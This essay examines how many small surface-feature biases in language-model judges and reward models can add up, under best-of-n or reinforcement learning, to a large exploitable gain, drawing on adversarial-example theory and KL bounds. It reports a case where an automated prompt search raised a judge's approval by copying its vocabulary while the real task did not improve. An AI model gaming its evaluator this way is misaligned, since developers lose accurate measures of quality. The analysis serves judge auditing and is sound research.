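# How many small judge biases can add up to one large exploitable direction

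## Judges, surface features and bias audits

In work on language models, a judge is a learned system that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and judges are cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand comparisons for five 2026 language models. Judges also respond to properties that have little to do with a text's quality, such as length, bold type or emotional tone. Many of these responses are small, so a developer who checks them one at a time may find nothing worrying. But an optimizer, which is any process that searches for high-scoring text, can change many properties at once and gain a little from each. The argument that these small gains can add up to a large one comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone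 has altered or searched for to make a model's output badly wrong.

### Reward models and prompted language models

A reward model is a network that gives a response one numerical score after training on human preferences. It usually begins as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the part that produces text and put a linear layer in its place. When the network has processed the prompt and the response, it holds a list of numbers, typically several thousand, at the position of the last token. This list is the last hidden state. The linear layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. In the notation of *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), slightly simplified, the score of response y to prompt x is

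r(x, y) = h(x, y) · w

where h is the hidden state and w the list of weights. Whatever the network has computed about the response, its content and its form alike, reaches the score through this one weighted sum. The layers below may be as nonlinear as they like; the last step is exactly linear.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns a pair of scores into a probability:

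P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 52.5%, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained in one pass over 82,000 preference pairs. It also reports that reward models built from smaller language models gave scores that followed a response's style more than its overall quality.

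A prompted language-model judge needs no new output layer and often no new training. A developer writes an instruction, inserts one or more responses, and takes the verdict from the model's generated text. Lukassen and colleagues used an instruction that lists six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and tells the model to ignore the order and length of the two answers. Other developers ask for a grade. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine language models grade applications from 1 to 10, and averaged four runs because the grades varied slightly between runs.

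A judge's verdicts and whole-number grades are coarser than a reward model's score, but a developer can get a finer number from the same judge model. *GRAM* (2025) uses the probability that the next token is "A" rather than "B". Typed decision models, a product type of 2026, return a probability for each allowed answer and generate no text. This difference will matter for audits because a small bias can change a probability without changing the verdict.

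### Surface features and sensitivity

A surface feature is a measurable property of a response that can change while the content stays the same. Most are counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) adds others, including the number of words in capitals.

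Suppose a reward model gives 2.31 to a four-sentence answer about how to descale a kettle, and 2.37 to the same sentences formatted as bullet points. The difference of 0.06 comes from the formatting. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 500 such pairs in *SteerRM*. They had a language model write each answer in Markdown, the markup that produces bullets and bold type, and then strip the markup without changing the words. The format gap is the Markdown version's score minus the plain version's score.

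An auditor needs a common unit to compare features such as bullets and exclamation marks. A judge's sensitivity to a feature is the change in its score when that feature moves by one standard deviation and all else stays fixed. If the number of bullets has a standard deviation of four across a typical set of answers, then the four bullets in the kettle example are one standard deviation, and the sensitivity is 0.06. Because judges use very different scales, it is useful to express the score in standard deviations too, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) does. Sensitivities can be large, as with the simulated judge in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which adds 1.3 points on a 25-point rubric per standard deviation of length. In that simulation, a system change improves the answers but also shortens them, and the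 judge's scores show no measurable effect.

Changing one surface feature while holding everything else fixed is hard, because an edit to one feature often changes others. Adding bullets, for example, also adds characters and line breaks. It can also be unclear whether a feature is only surface. Numbered steps may well make a recipe easier to follow, in which case a higher score for them is partly deserved. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias formally. It treats a judge's output as a function of task-related quality and task-irrelevant attributes, and calls the judge biased when a change in the attributes systematically shifts the output while quality stays the same. Under this definition, missing a factual mistake is an error but not a bias.

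### Two forms of bias audit

A bias audit measures a judge's sensitivity to named features and passes those below some threshold. Auditors do this in two ways.

One way to audit a judge for bias is to edit a single feature and score again. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, provide an unusually clean example because they used computer code, which they could run to check correctness. For each of 353 programming problems, they took a correct solution and a version with one small bug, then made a copy of each with added comments and docstrings (explanatory text that does not affect what the program does). A public reward model scored all four. Comments raised the score by 0.083 on correct code and by 0.154 on buggy code. Without comments, correct code scored 0.158 higher than buggy code. Buggy code with comments therefore scored about as well as correct code without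 them, and the correct code received the higher score 50.7% of the time.

Auditors need to describe each edit carefully. In the same study, a single bare comment line lowered the score by 0.20 to 0.23, while docstrings raised it. An auditor who grouped both as "amount of commentary" could have found an average effect near zero.

When a judge returns only verdicts, auditors can measure bias by counting how often a verdict changes. Lukassen and colleagues inserted cues such as a fake citation or a claimed majority opinion into pairs of answers and counted the changed verdicts. They subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is run twice, and reported a bias only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval exceeded 5 verdicts in 100. They call this margin a judgment call and also report results for margins of 2 and 10. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) likewise tests against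 a flip rate of 5%. A judge can pass such a test because the auditor has shown that the effect is below the margin, or because the auditor has failed to show that it is above. Lukassen and colleagues separate these cases and label the second "unclear". None of the five 2026 language models they tested counted as having a position bias, though swapping the two answers changed up to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

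A flip count can also miss changes in the score. For four of the cues, the median typed decision model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Lukassen and colleagues note that a cue that never flips a verdict still moves the score, which matters wherever someone uses the score as a reward in training.

The other form of audit uses unedited responses. The auditor measures a list of features on many scored responses, then fits a regression that predicts the score from all the features together. Each coefficient estimates the judge's sensitivity to one feature. Pagan and colleagues did this for 5,500 cover letters and 19 features, separately for each of their nine judges. They used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to keep them stable when features are correlated. Similarity to the job advertisement had the largest average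 coefficient, about 0.83, but it is arguably a content feature rather than a surface one. Readability came next at about 0.30, and the remaining features were weaker.

A feature usually passes a regression audit if its coefficient is small or the auditor cannot distinguish it from zero. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the method to human voters in a French chatbot arena, where people compare two anonymous answers. Bold type was clearly associated with winning, at +11.0% after controlling for length and vocabulary. Lists had an estimate of +1.7%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so they would pass. Without the controls for length and vocabulary, the estimate for bold was +20.4%, which shows how much a coefficient depends on the other features in the model.

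An auditor can also set one threshold for all the surface features together. Weon and Kang attempt a correction only if the features jointly explain at least 5% of the variance in the score. The features explained 28.3% for the reward model on code, but only 3.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it judged whether sentences answer a question. Even 3.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between the score and the best-fitting combination of features.

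Editing responses gives stronger evidence of cause but tests only one feature at a time. Regression covers many features with little work, but if better writers also use more bullets, the coefficient for bullets partly reflects the quality of the writing. Both kinds of audit use an audit distribution, a fixed set of responses that the auditor chose beforehand.

### Ranking answers and training models

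A small bias matters differently in a judge's two main uses. When a judge ranks finished answers, to compare chatbots, screen applications or filter data, a small bias mostly tips close calls. Across most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried, typed decision models flipped 30% of the verdicts they gave with a probability below 0.6, against 3% of those above 0.9. Even so, in the worst pairing that Pagan and colleagues found, the choice of writing model alone pushed about two of twenty-five well-qualified candidates off the shortlist. When a developer instead trains a model to raise the judge's score, a steady advantage of 0.06 counts on every prompt, not only on close calls.

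Best-of-n selection sits between the two. The developer draws n responses from a language model, called the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest. The model's weights don't change, and the reference policy could have written any response that is kept, but selection shifts the distribution of outputs. The usual measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the reference policy is the KL divergence, in units called nats. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a bound for best-of-n of log n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen samples give at most 1.84 nats and a thousand at most 5.91, so the shift grows slowly as n increases. If all sixteen responses are equally good, which one the developer keeps depends on their surface features and chance.

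Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The model writes responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of movement. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the judge's score arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies token by token. The best possible solution has a simple form, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states: each response keeps its old probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the total is one. With β at 0.05, the bulleted kettle answer and its lead of 0.06 become 3.3 times as likely, relative to the plain one, as before training. A sensitivity that many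 auditors would pass can more than triple the odds of bullets. The penalty is also no longer universal. The developers of *Nemotron-Cascade* set it to zero when they trained against their reward model. And where it is present it only limits the damage: *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, which restricts how far the model may move and leaves the faulty score as it was.

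### Exploitability

A judge's exploitability is how much an optimizer can raise the score, within a stated limit, without improving true quality. The limit might be a number of samples, a number of nats or a maximum edit size, and exploitability means little without one. Wahi defines a closely related gap, the average score minus the average true quality, and suggests comparing it before and after optimization. A judge that is too generous by the same amount everywhere has a large gap but no exploitability, because every response gets the same extra score. Wahi also distinguishes what an optimizer could reach in principle from what a given search procedure finds.

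In one reported case, an automated search revised the instructions of a model in a production system. One revision raised a judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

An audit could catch a vocabulary preference that strong. But suppose an auditor tests 400 surface features, finds that moving any one of them by one standard deviation changes the score by 0.02 standard deviations, and passes any feature with an effect below 0.05. All 400 pass. Moving all of them together by one standard deviation, each in the direction that raises the score, would gain 400 × 0.02 = 8 standard deviations if the effects add. If scores are normally distributed, that is more than the usual gap between the best and worst of a thousand ordinary answers.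 How much of that gain an optimizer can get depends on how much the features overlap, whether their effects add, and how far a sample budget or KL penalty lets the text move.

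## The linear explanation of adversarial examples

The argument about adding up small effects began with images. Around 2013, researchers found that they could make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers first attributed this to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed instead that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

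### The derivation

Take a classifier that is only a weighted sum. Its input x is a list of n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and its score is

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Now let someone change each input by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues motivate this limit by the precision of the data. A typical digital image has 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes of that size. If η is the list of changes, the new score is

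w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Only the last term is new, and it is a sum of n products wᵢηᵢ. Because the limit applies to each input separately, an attacker can maximise each product on its own. The best choice is to raise an input by ε if its weight is positive and lower it by ε if its weight is negative, which gives ε|wᵢ| every time. In symbols the best change is η = ε · sign(w), and the score rises by

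ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. No input has moved by more than ε, however many inputs there are. The gain, though, grows in proportion to n.

Suppose, for illustration, that an image has 28 by 28 pixels, giving 784 inputs, that every weight has size 0.05, and that ε is 0.25 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changing one pixel can then move the score by only 0.0125, but changing all 784 together can move it by 9.8. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a picture with a score of 5 has a 99.3% probability of belonging to its class. The attack lowers the score to −4.8 and the probability to 0.8%.

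Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, with equal odds, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect grows only with the square root of n. Here it is 0.0125 × √784, or 0.35, so the picture's score stays near 5. To match the deliberate attack, the total effect of the noise would have to be 28 standard deviations from its average. A classifier can therefore be stable under blur, grain and other ordinary disturbances and still be very fragile to changes in a particular direction.

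Deep networks do not have one fixed list of weights, but at any given image they have slopes: the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats those slopes as if they were the weights of a linear model. With J as the network's training loss, the change is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

and one backward pass through the network supplies the gradient. For a linear classifier the method is exact. For a deep network it works only as far as the network stays close to its own straight-line approximation, so its success rate is itself a test of the linear explanation.

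### The 2014 results on images

The clearest case was logistic regression, a model that really is a weighted sum, applied to handwritten 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but nearly all pixels in these images are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. Much smaller changes were enough on large photographs, where Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

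A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues followed single images along the attack direction as they increased the perturbation size ε. The network's raw class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples occupied only small, scattered regions, the wrong answers would have appeared and disappeared as ε grew.

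Adversarial training, which uses both ordinary images and fresh adversarial versions of them at each step, cut the maxout network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still 81.4% confident on average in its remaining mistakes. Training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. This failure follows from the coin-toss arithmetic, since random noise almost never points along the weights. Developers have since tried adversarial training on reward models.

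Averaging the outputs of several networks also failed to prevent these errors. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starts, misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in one direction raises the same wrong score in all of them.

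### Whether dimension is enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept the algebra but dispute the conclusion. The gain εmn grows with n, but the score w · x is also a sum of n terms. If the pixels and weights keep the same distribution as the image grows, the score grows too, and the attack gets no stronger relative to the score.

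Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the digit images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. Linear classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To flip the classification of 99% of the digits, they needed a change with a total length (the square root of the summed squares) of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the extra inputs barely reduced the change needed per pixel.

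They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images puts weights near zero on the left half and near 1 on the right. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker has to move all 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5, which turns them mid-grey. A person would also place that image halfway between the classes. So no small change can fool this model, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

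So the size of the gain settles nothing until one compares it with the score it has to overcome. The class flips when ε times the total weight exceeds the size of the score, or

ε > |w · x| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the same ratio for the linear case. For the half-white images it is 2,500 / 5,000, or 0.5, at any resolution, because every pixel that carries weight moves the score in the same direction. But if the contributions to an ordinary input's score mostly cancel, the score grows with √n, as in the coin tosses, while the total weight grows with n. The ratio then shrinks as 1/√n, so more inputs make the attack easier. Petersen and Zech similarly conclude that when the weights point in a random direction in high dimension, the change needed is probably small.

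This reading also explains the result for the enlarged digits. Tanay and Griffin made the new pixels by interpolating between the old ones and adding a little noise, so neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other and affect the score together. The 200 by 200 images therefore have 40,000 inputs, but not many more independent ones than the originals.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin argue instead that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data. Training images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and in some directions they hardly vary. A classifier can therefore weight such a direction heavily without changing its answers on the training images. This tilts the boundary towards the data, so an attacker, who can change an image in any direction, needs only a small change to cross it.

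In one of their calculations, the data's variance in the tilted direction is a millionth of its variance in the main direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. What happens to the distance follows from a formula in their later article, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018). For two classes of equal size, the average distance from the data to the boundary is

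½ × (distance between the class averages) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two averages. Between 9 and 81 degrees that distance shrinks to less than a sixth. A test on ordinary data would hardly tell the two classifiers apart.

Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. When they varied regularisation (a penalty on large weights) for the 3s and 7s, the tilt angle ranged from about 4 degrees under a heavy penalty to 83 degrees under a light one, and test error was lowest in between. Even the best-performing penalty did not protect a classifier trained after a common preprocessing step that rescales every direction to equal variance. Its error rate was only 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel distance could flip its answer, because the rescaling had magnified directions in which the images barely varied.

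This is consistent with the derivation, because tilting is one way for a model to acquire a large total weight while its ordinary scores stay modest, which is exactly when the ratio is small. But it refutes the stronger claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. It also weakens the example of the 3s and 7s as evidence about deep networks. Tanay and Griffin point out that the perturbation there is plainly visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the one that fooled GoogLeNet looks like fine random noise.

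### Later experiments on linearity and dimension

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary the suspected causes one at a time. To weaken linearity, they trained digit classifiers with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. Confidence on the altered images clearly depended on the penalty, but accuracy did not, since the accuracy curves for different penalties crossed repeatedly as the perturbation size ε increased. They conclude that linearity is related to confident mistakes, but that this test cannot establish that it causes the loss of accuracy.

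This is roughly what the ratio predicts. If a penalty halves every weight in a linear classifier, it halves both the score and the attacker's gain, so the class still flips at the same ε and only the confidence drops. The match is only rough because a penalty does not shrink all weights equally and these were four-layer networks. Still, the crossing curves are evidence against the idea that large weights alone are the problem, and they don't undermine the comparison between gain and score.

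Geometry had a clearer effect. Li and colleagues trained the same network design on three image sets, each with eleven equally sized classes. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so images from different classes could be nearly identical. The second used ordinary object categories, and the third used separate bands of brightness. Robustness rose with the distance between classes relative to the spread within them. It was lowest for styles, higher for objects and highest for bands, and it fell when the researchers made the bands overlap. This supports Tanay and Griffin's emphasis on how near the data lie to the boundary, although all these tests used a deliberately weak attack.

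Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on dimension itself in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank high-resolution pictures to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of inputs changed. They trained 192 networks on images of vegetable seeds, images of food and AI-generated images, with four network designs and four defence settings. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attacker needs to change the network's answer on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the change needed to beat the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on AI-generated images. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case but one, but attackers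 still beat it with less distortion at higher resolution.

These results contradict a simple reading of Tanay and Griffin, but they don't establish the original claim either. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of pixels by 39. The squared change per pixel would have stayed constant if the attack had gained nothing from the extra inputs, as with the enlarged digits, and would have fallen 39-fold if the total length of the change had stayed constant. The measured drops lie between these two. The results may differ from those for the digits because a photograph at higher resolution contains new detail, not just copies of old pixels. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated images, where the network had to identify which program made each picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe this task as relying on weaker cues.

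The attacker's freedom seems to matter separately from the size of the network's input. One of the four designs resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so a larger original gives the attacker more pixels to set without giving the network more to process. On the food images, without any defence, the distortion needed to fool this design fell from 3.99 to 0.61 millionths as the original picture grew. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) isolates the effect of the attacker's freedom by keeping the image size fixed and restricting the attacker to a chosen number of directions.

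Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not identify the cause of this trend, which could be geometry, the structure of real images or the way deep networks are built. Several theorems derive adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional space, but they assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through that space. The measured classes instead occupied a smaller share of it as resolution increased. With those measurements, one well-known lower bound on the probability of a successful attack falls below zero and is therefore uninformative.

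### Whether the small signals are real

The derivation takes the weights as given. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that a network learns such weights because many of the small signals are predictive. They call these signals non-robust features, meaning patterns in the data that help identify the class but that mean nothing to people and that a small change can reverse.

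In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures until a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat", which a person would see as a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises the result: new networks trained only on these images classified ordinary, unaltered pictures well. If the alterations had been quirks of one overfitted network, the new networks would have learned nothing about real cats from them. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed the non-robust features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

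Later papers have narrowed this conclusion. An altered image of a dog might contain faint traces of the features people use to recognize cats. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, finds that such traces can explain at least 23.5 points of the new networks' 88% accuracy, which leaves most of it unexplained. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructs adversarial examples that come from faults in the classifier rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that both kinds exist, those that use patterns in the data and those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

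Non-robust features fit the derivation closely. As Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, explains, Ilyas and colleagues count a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and judge its value under attack by the correlation that survives the worst allowed change. For a feature that is itself a weighted sum of inputs, the derivation gives the answer directly:

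usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × total weight

If an attacker can lower a feature's correlation of 0.3 by 0.5, it becomes −0.2. The feature then helps on ordinary data and misleads on altered data, though the network has not changed. Ilyas and colleagues therefore explain why the network has these weights, but the weights add up in the same way whether training found real patterns, fitted noise or produced many small weights in some other way, such as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The remedy depends on where the weights came from. More data and stronger regularisation can remove weights that come from fitting noise, but removing weights on predictive signals lowers accuracy.

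### From pixels to a judge's surface features

For a judge, the inputs are properties of a response and the weights are the judge's sensitivities to them. Unlike the changes in an attack on an image, changes to a response can be visible, such as added bullet points, but they must leave its true quality unchanged. The counterpart of the image attack is the aggregate direction, the joint change in many surface features that raises the judge's score fastest, with each feature changed according to the judge's sensitivity to it.

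The half-white images show why a large total weight is harmless if it is on relevant inputs. The classifier for those images had a total weight of 5,000, all on pixels that define the class, so the only way to raise its score was to change what the picture showed. A judge with all its weight on accuracy and relevance would be safe in the same way. The useful comparison is therefore between the total weight on irrelevant inputs and the total weight on relevant ones.

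Suppose the judge in the earlier example, whose score moves by 0.02 standard deviations for each of 400 surface features, also responds to 21 aspects of content. Each aspect of content counts ten times as much as a surface feature, moving the score by 0.2 standard deviations. If all of these vary independently across ordinary answers, content accounts for 84% of the variance in the score, and the score has a correlation of 0.92 with the part of it that reflects content. This is a good judge by the usual standards, but its total weight on content is only 21 × 0.2 = 4.2, compared with 400 × 0.02 = 8 on surface features. If one answer is a standard deviation worse than another on every aspect of content, but a standard deviation further in the direction the judge favors on every surface feature, the worse answer scores 3.8 standard deviations higher.

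Across ordinary answers, the effects of the 400 surface features on the judge's score mostly cancel, just as the effects of random noise on a classifier do. An optimizer chooses the features so that their effects add, which is why correlation measured on ordinary answers is misleading.

Boundary tilting adds a hazard when sensitivity is measured in standard deviations, because the result depends on how much a feature varies in the audit distribution. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with a table, but only one in 600 audited answers has one. The feature's standard deviation is about 0.04, so its sensitivity is about 0.02, which is below a threshold of 0.05 and passes the audit. An optimizer that adds a table to every answer moves the feature by about 25 standard deviations and gains the full 0.5.

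The analogy is weakest in how freely the attacker can change the input. An attacker can change each pixel of an image independently, but the surface features of a text are linked. Adding bullets, for example, also adds line breaks. A language model under optimization can also only move towards texts that it has some chance of producing.

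## How small sensitivities add up under different limits

The combined effect of many small biases depends on how freely an optimizer can change a text. If it has full control over every surface feature, as an attacker has over the pixels of an image, it can exploit every bias fully. Under other limits, it may get a tenth of that effect or less.

### Four premises and a simple model

The argument that small biases add up to a large one has four premises:

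1. The judge's score is roughly additive, so changing several surface features together has about the same effect as the sum of the separate changes.
2. The judge has many sensitivities that are small but not zero.
3. Each of these sensitivities is below the threshold of the bias audit.
4. An optimizer can move many of the features together, each in the direction that raises the score.

If all four are true, a judge can pass its audit while an optimizer raises its score by many times the audit's threshold without making the text any better. To put numbers on this, write the score of a response as

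score = q + ε₁f₁ + ε₂f₂ + … + εₙfₙ

Here q is the response's true quality, fᵢ is how many standard deviations surface feature i is from its average under the reference policy, and εᵢ is the judge's sensitivity to that feature. This εᵢ corresponds to a weight, whereas ε in the image derivation was the size of the allowed change. Everything after q is the bias term, and exploitability is how far an optimizer can raise the bias term's average within a given limit. The model assumes that the terms add exactly and that quality varies independently of the surface features.

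The judge in the earlier example has 400 surface features, each with a sensitivity of 0.02 points, which is below the audit threshold of 0.05. If the features vary independently and true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the bias term has a standard deviation of only 0.02 × √400 = 0.4 points across ordinary responses, and the score's correlation with quality is 0.93.

### Limits on each feature and on the number of edits

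If an optimizer may move each feature by at most one standard deviation, the gain is the same kind of sum as for pixels,

|ε₁| + |ε₂| + … + |εₙ|

which comes to 8 points in the example, or eight times the standard deviation of quality. A filter that rejects any response with an unusual value on some feature imposes a limit like this. It does nothing about combinations, so a text that is one standard deviation out on all 400 features would get through, although no ordinary writer would produce one.

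Someone who revises a finished text by hand can make only a limited number of edits. If they can make k edits, each of which moves one feature by one standard deviation, the most they can gain is the sum of the k largest absolute sensitivities |εᵢ|. Ten edits gain 0.2 points in the example, and would gain the same if the judge had 4,000 such features. The audit does protect against this kind of revision, because every sensitivity is below 0.05 and ten edits must therefore gain less than 0.5 points.

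Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule. For small changes, the most an attacker can gain is the size of the limit times a measure of the sensitivities that mathematicians call the dual norm. Which measure applies depends on the limit:

- If the limit is on the largest single movement, the measure is the sum of the absolute sensitivities, which is 8 in the example.
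- If the limit is on the total of all the movements, only the largest sensitivity counts, which is 0.02.
- If the limit is on straight-line distance, the measure is the square root of the summed squared sensitivities, which is 0.4.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct the claim that the gain grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A network with n inputs usually starts with weights of a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so the sum of the absolute weights grows only in proportion to √n. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training but eventually vanished under strong regularisation. A judge's sensitivities might shrink in a similar way. If the number of features rises from 400 to 1,600 but the bias term keeps its standard deviation of 0.4 points, each sensitivity falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The limit of one standard deviation per feature then allows a gain of 16 points,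 instead of the 32 it would allow if the sensitivities had stayed at 0.02.

### A limit on KL divergence

For best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, the usual limit is on KL divergence from the reference policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under this limit for an optimizer that maximizes only the bias term. The derivation assumes that the features are jointly normal under the reference policy. Their covariance matrix Σ has ones on the diagonal, and its other entries are the correlations between pairs of features.

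With a KL penalty of price β, the best policy multiplies each old probability by exp(score/β), as in the kettle example. The old density of the features is proportional to exp(−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f) and the bias term is εᵀf, so the new density is proportional to

exp(−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + εᵀf/β)

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. Its mean has moved from zero to

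m = Σε/β

The average of the bias term has therefore risen by εᵀm, which is εᵀΣε/β. For two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, the KL divergence is ½ mᵀΣ⁻¹m, and here that equals εᵀΣε/(2β²). Setting this equal to a budget of K nats fixes β at √(εᵀΣε/(2K)), and putting that value into the gain produces

gain = √(2K · εᵀΣε)

The quantity εᵀΣε is simply the variance of the bias term across ordinary responses. If s is its standard deviation, the gain is s√(2K).

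No other policy within the budget does better. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof. By a standard inequality, a policy that is K nats from the reference policy can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most K/t + ts²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to every score whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, replacing s with a number that bounds the tails. For a given K, the bound depends only on how scores vary under the reference policy, so a better algorithm cannot raise it.

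*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact expression for the gain that needs no assumption about the distribution. The gain equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the old and new policies, one in each direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the square-root rule. When the distribution is normal, however, both divergences equal K, so the expression reduces to β × 2K, which equals the s√(2K) given by the square-root rule.

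Some optimizers get closer to this ceiling than others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the ceiling for a summarization task and a safety task, and compared it with best-of-n selection (using up to 10,000 samples) and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Best-of-n was on or near the ceiling at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. So the formula is a fair estimate for best-of-n and an upper bound for reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

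Reinforcement learning can produce many more nats of KL divergence, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If the optimizer's gain stayed at a fixed fraction of the ceiling, it would then grow in proportion to the number of steps.

### What 2 nats gain in the example

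Two nats is a modest budget, about what a developer spends by keeping the best of 19 responses. With K = 2 the factor √(2K) is also 2, so the ceiling is two standard deviations of whatever the optimizer is raising. (The best of 19 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the ceiling is slightly generous.)

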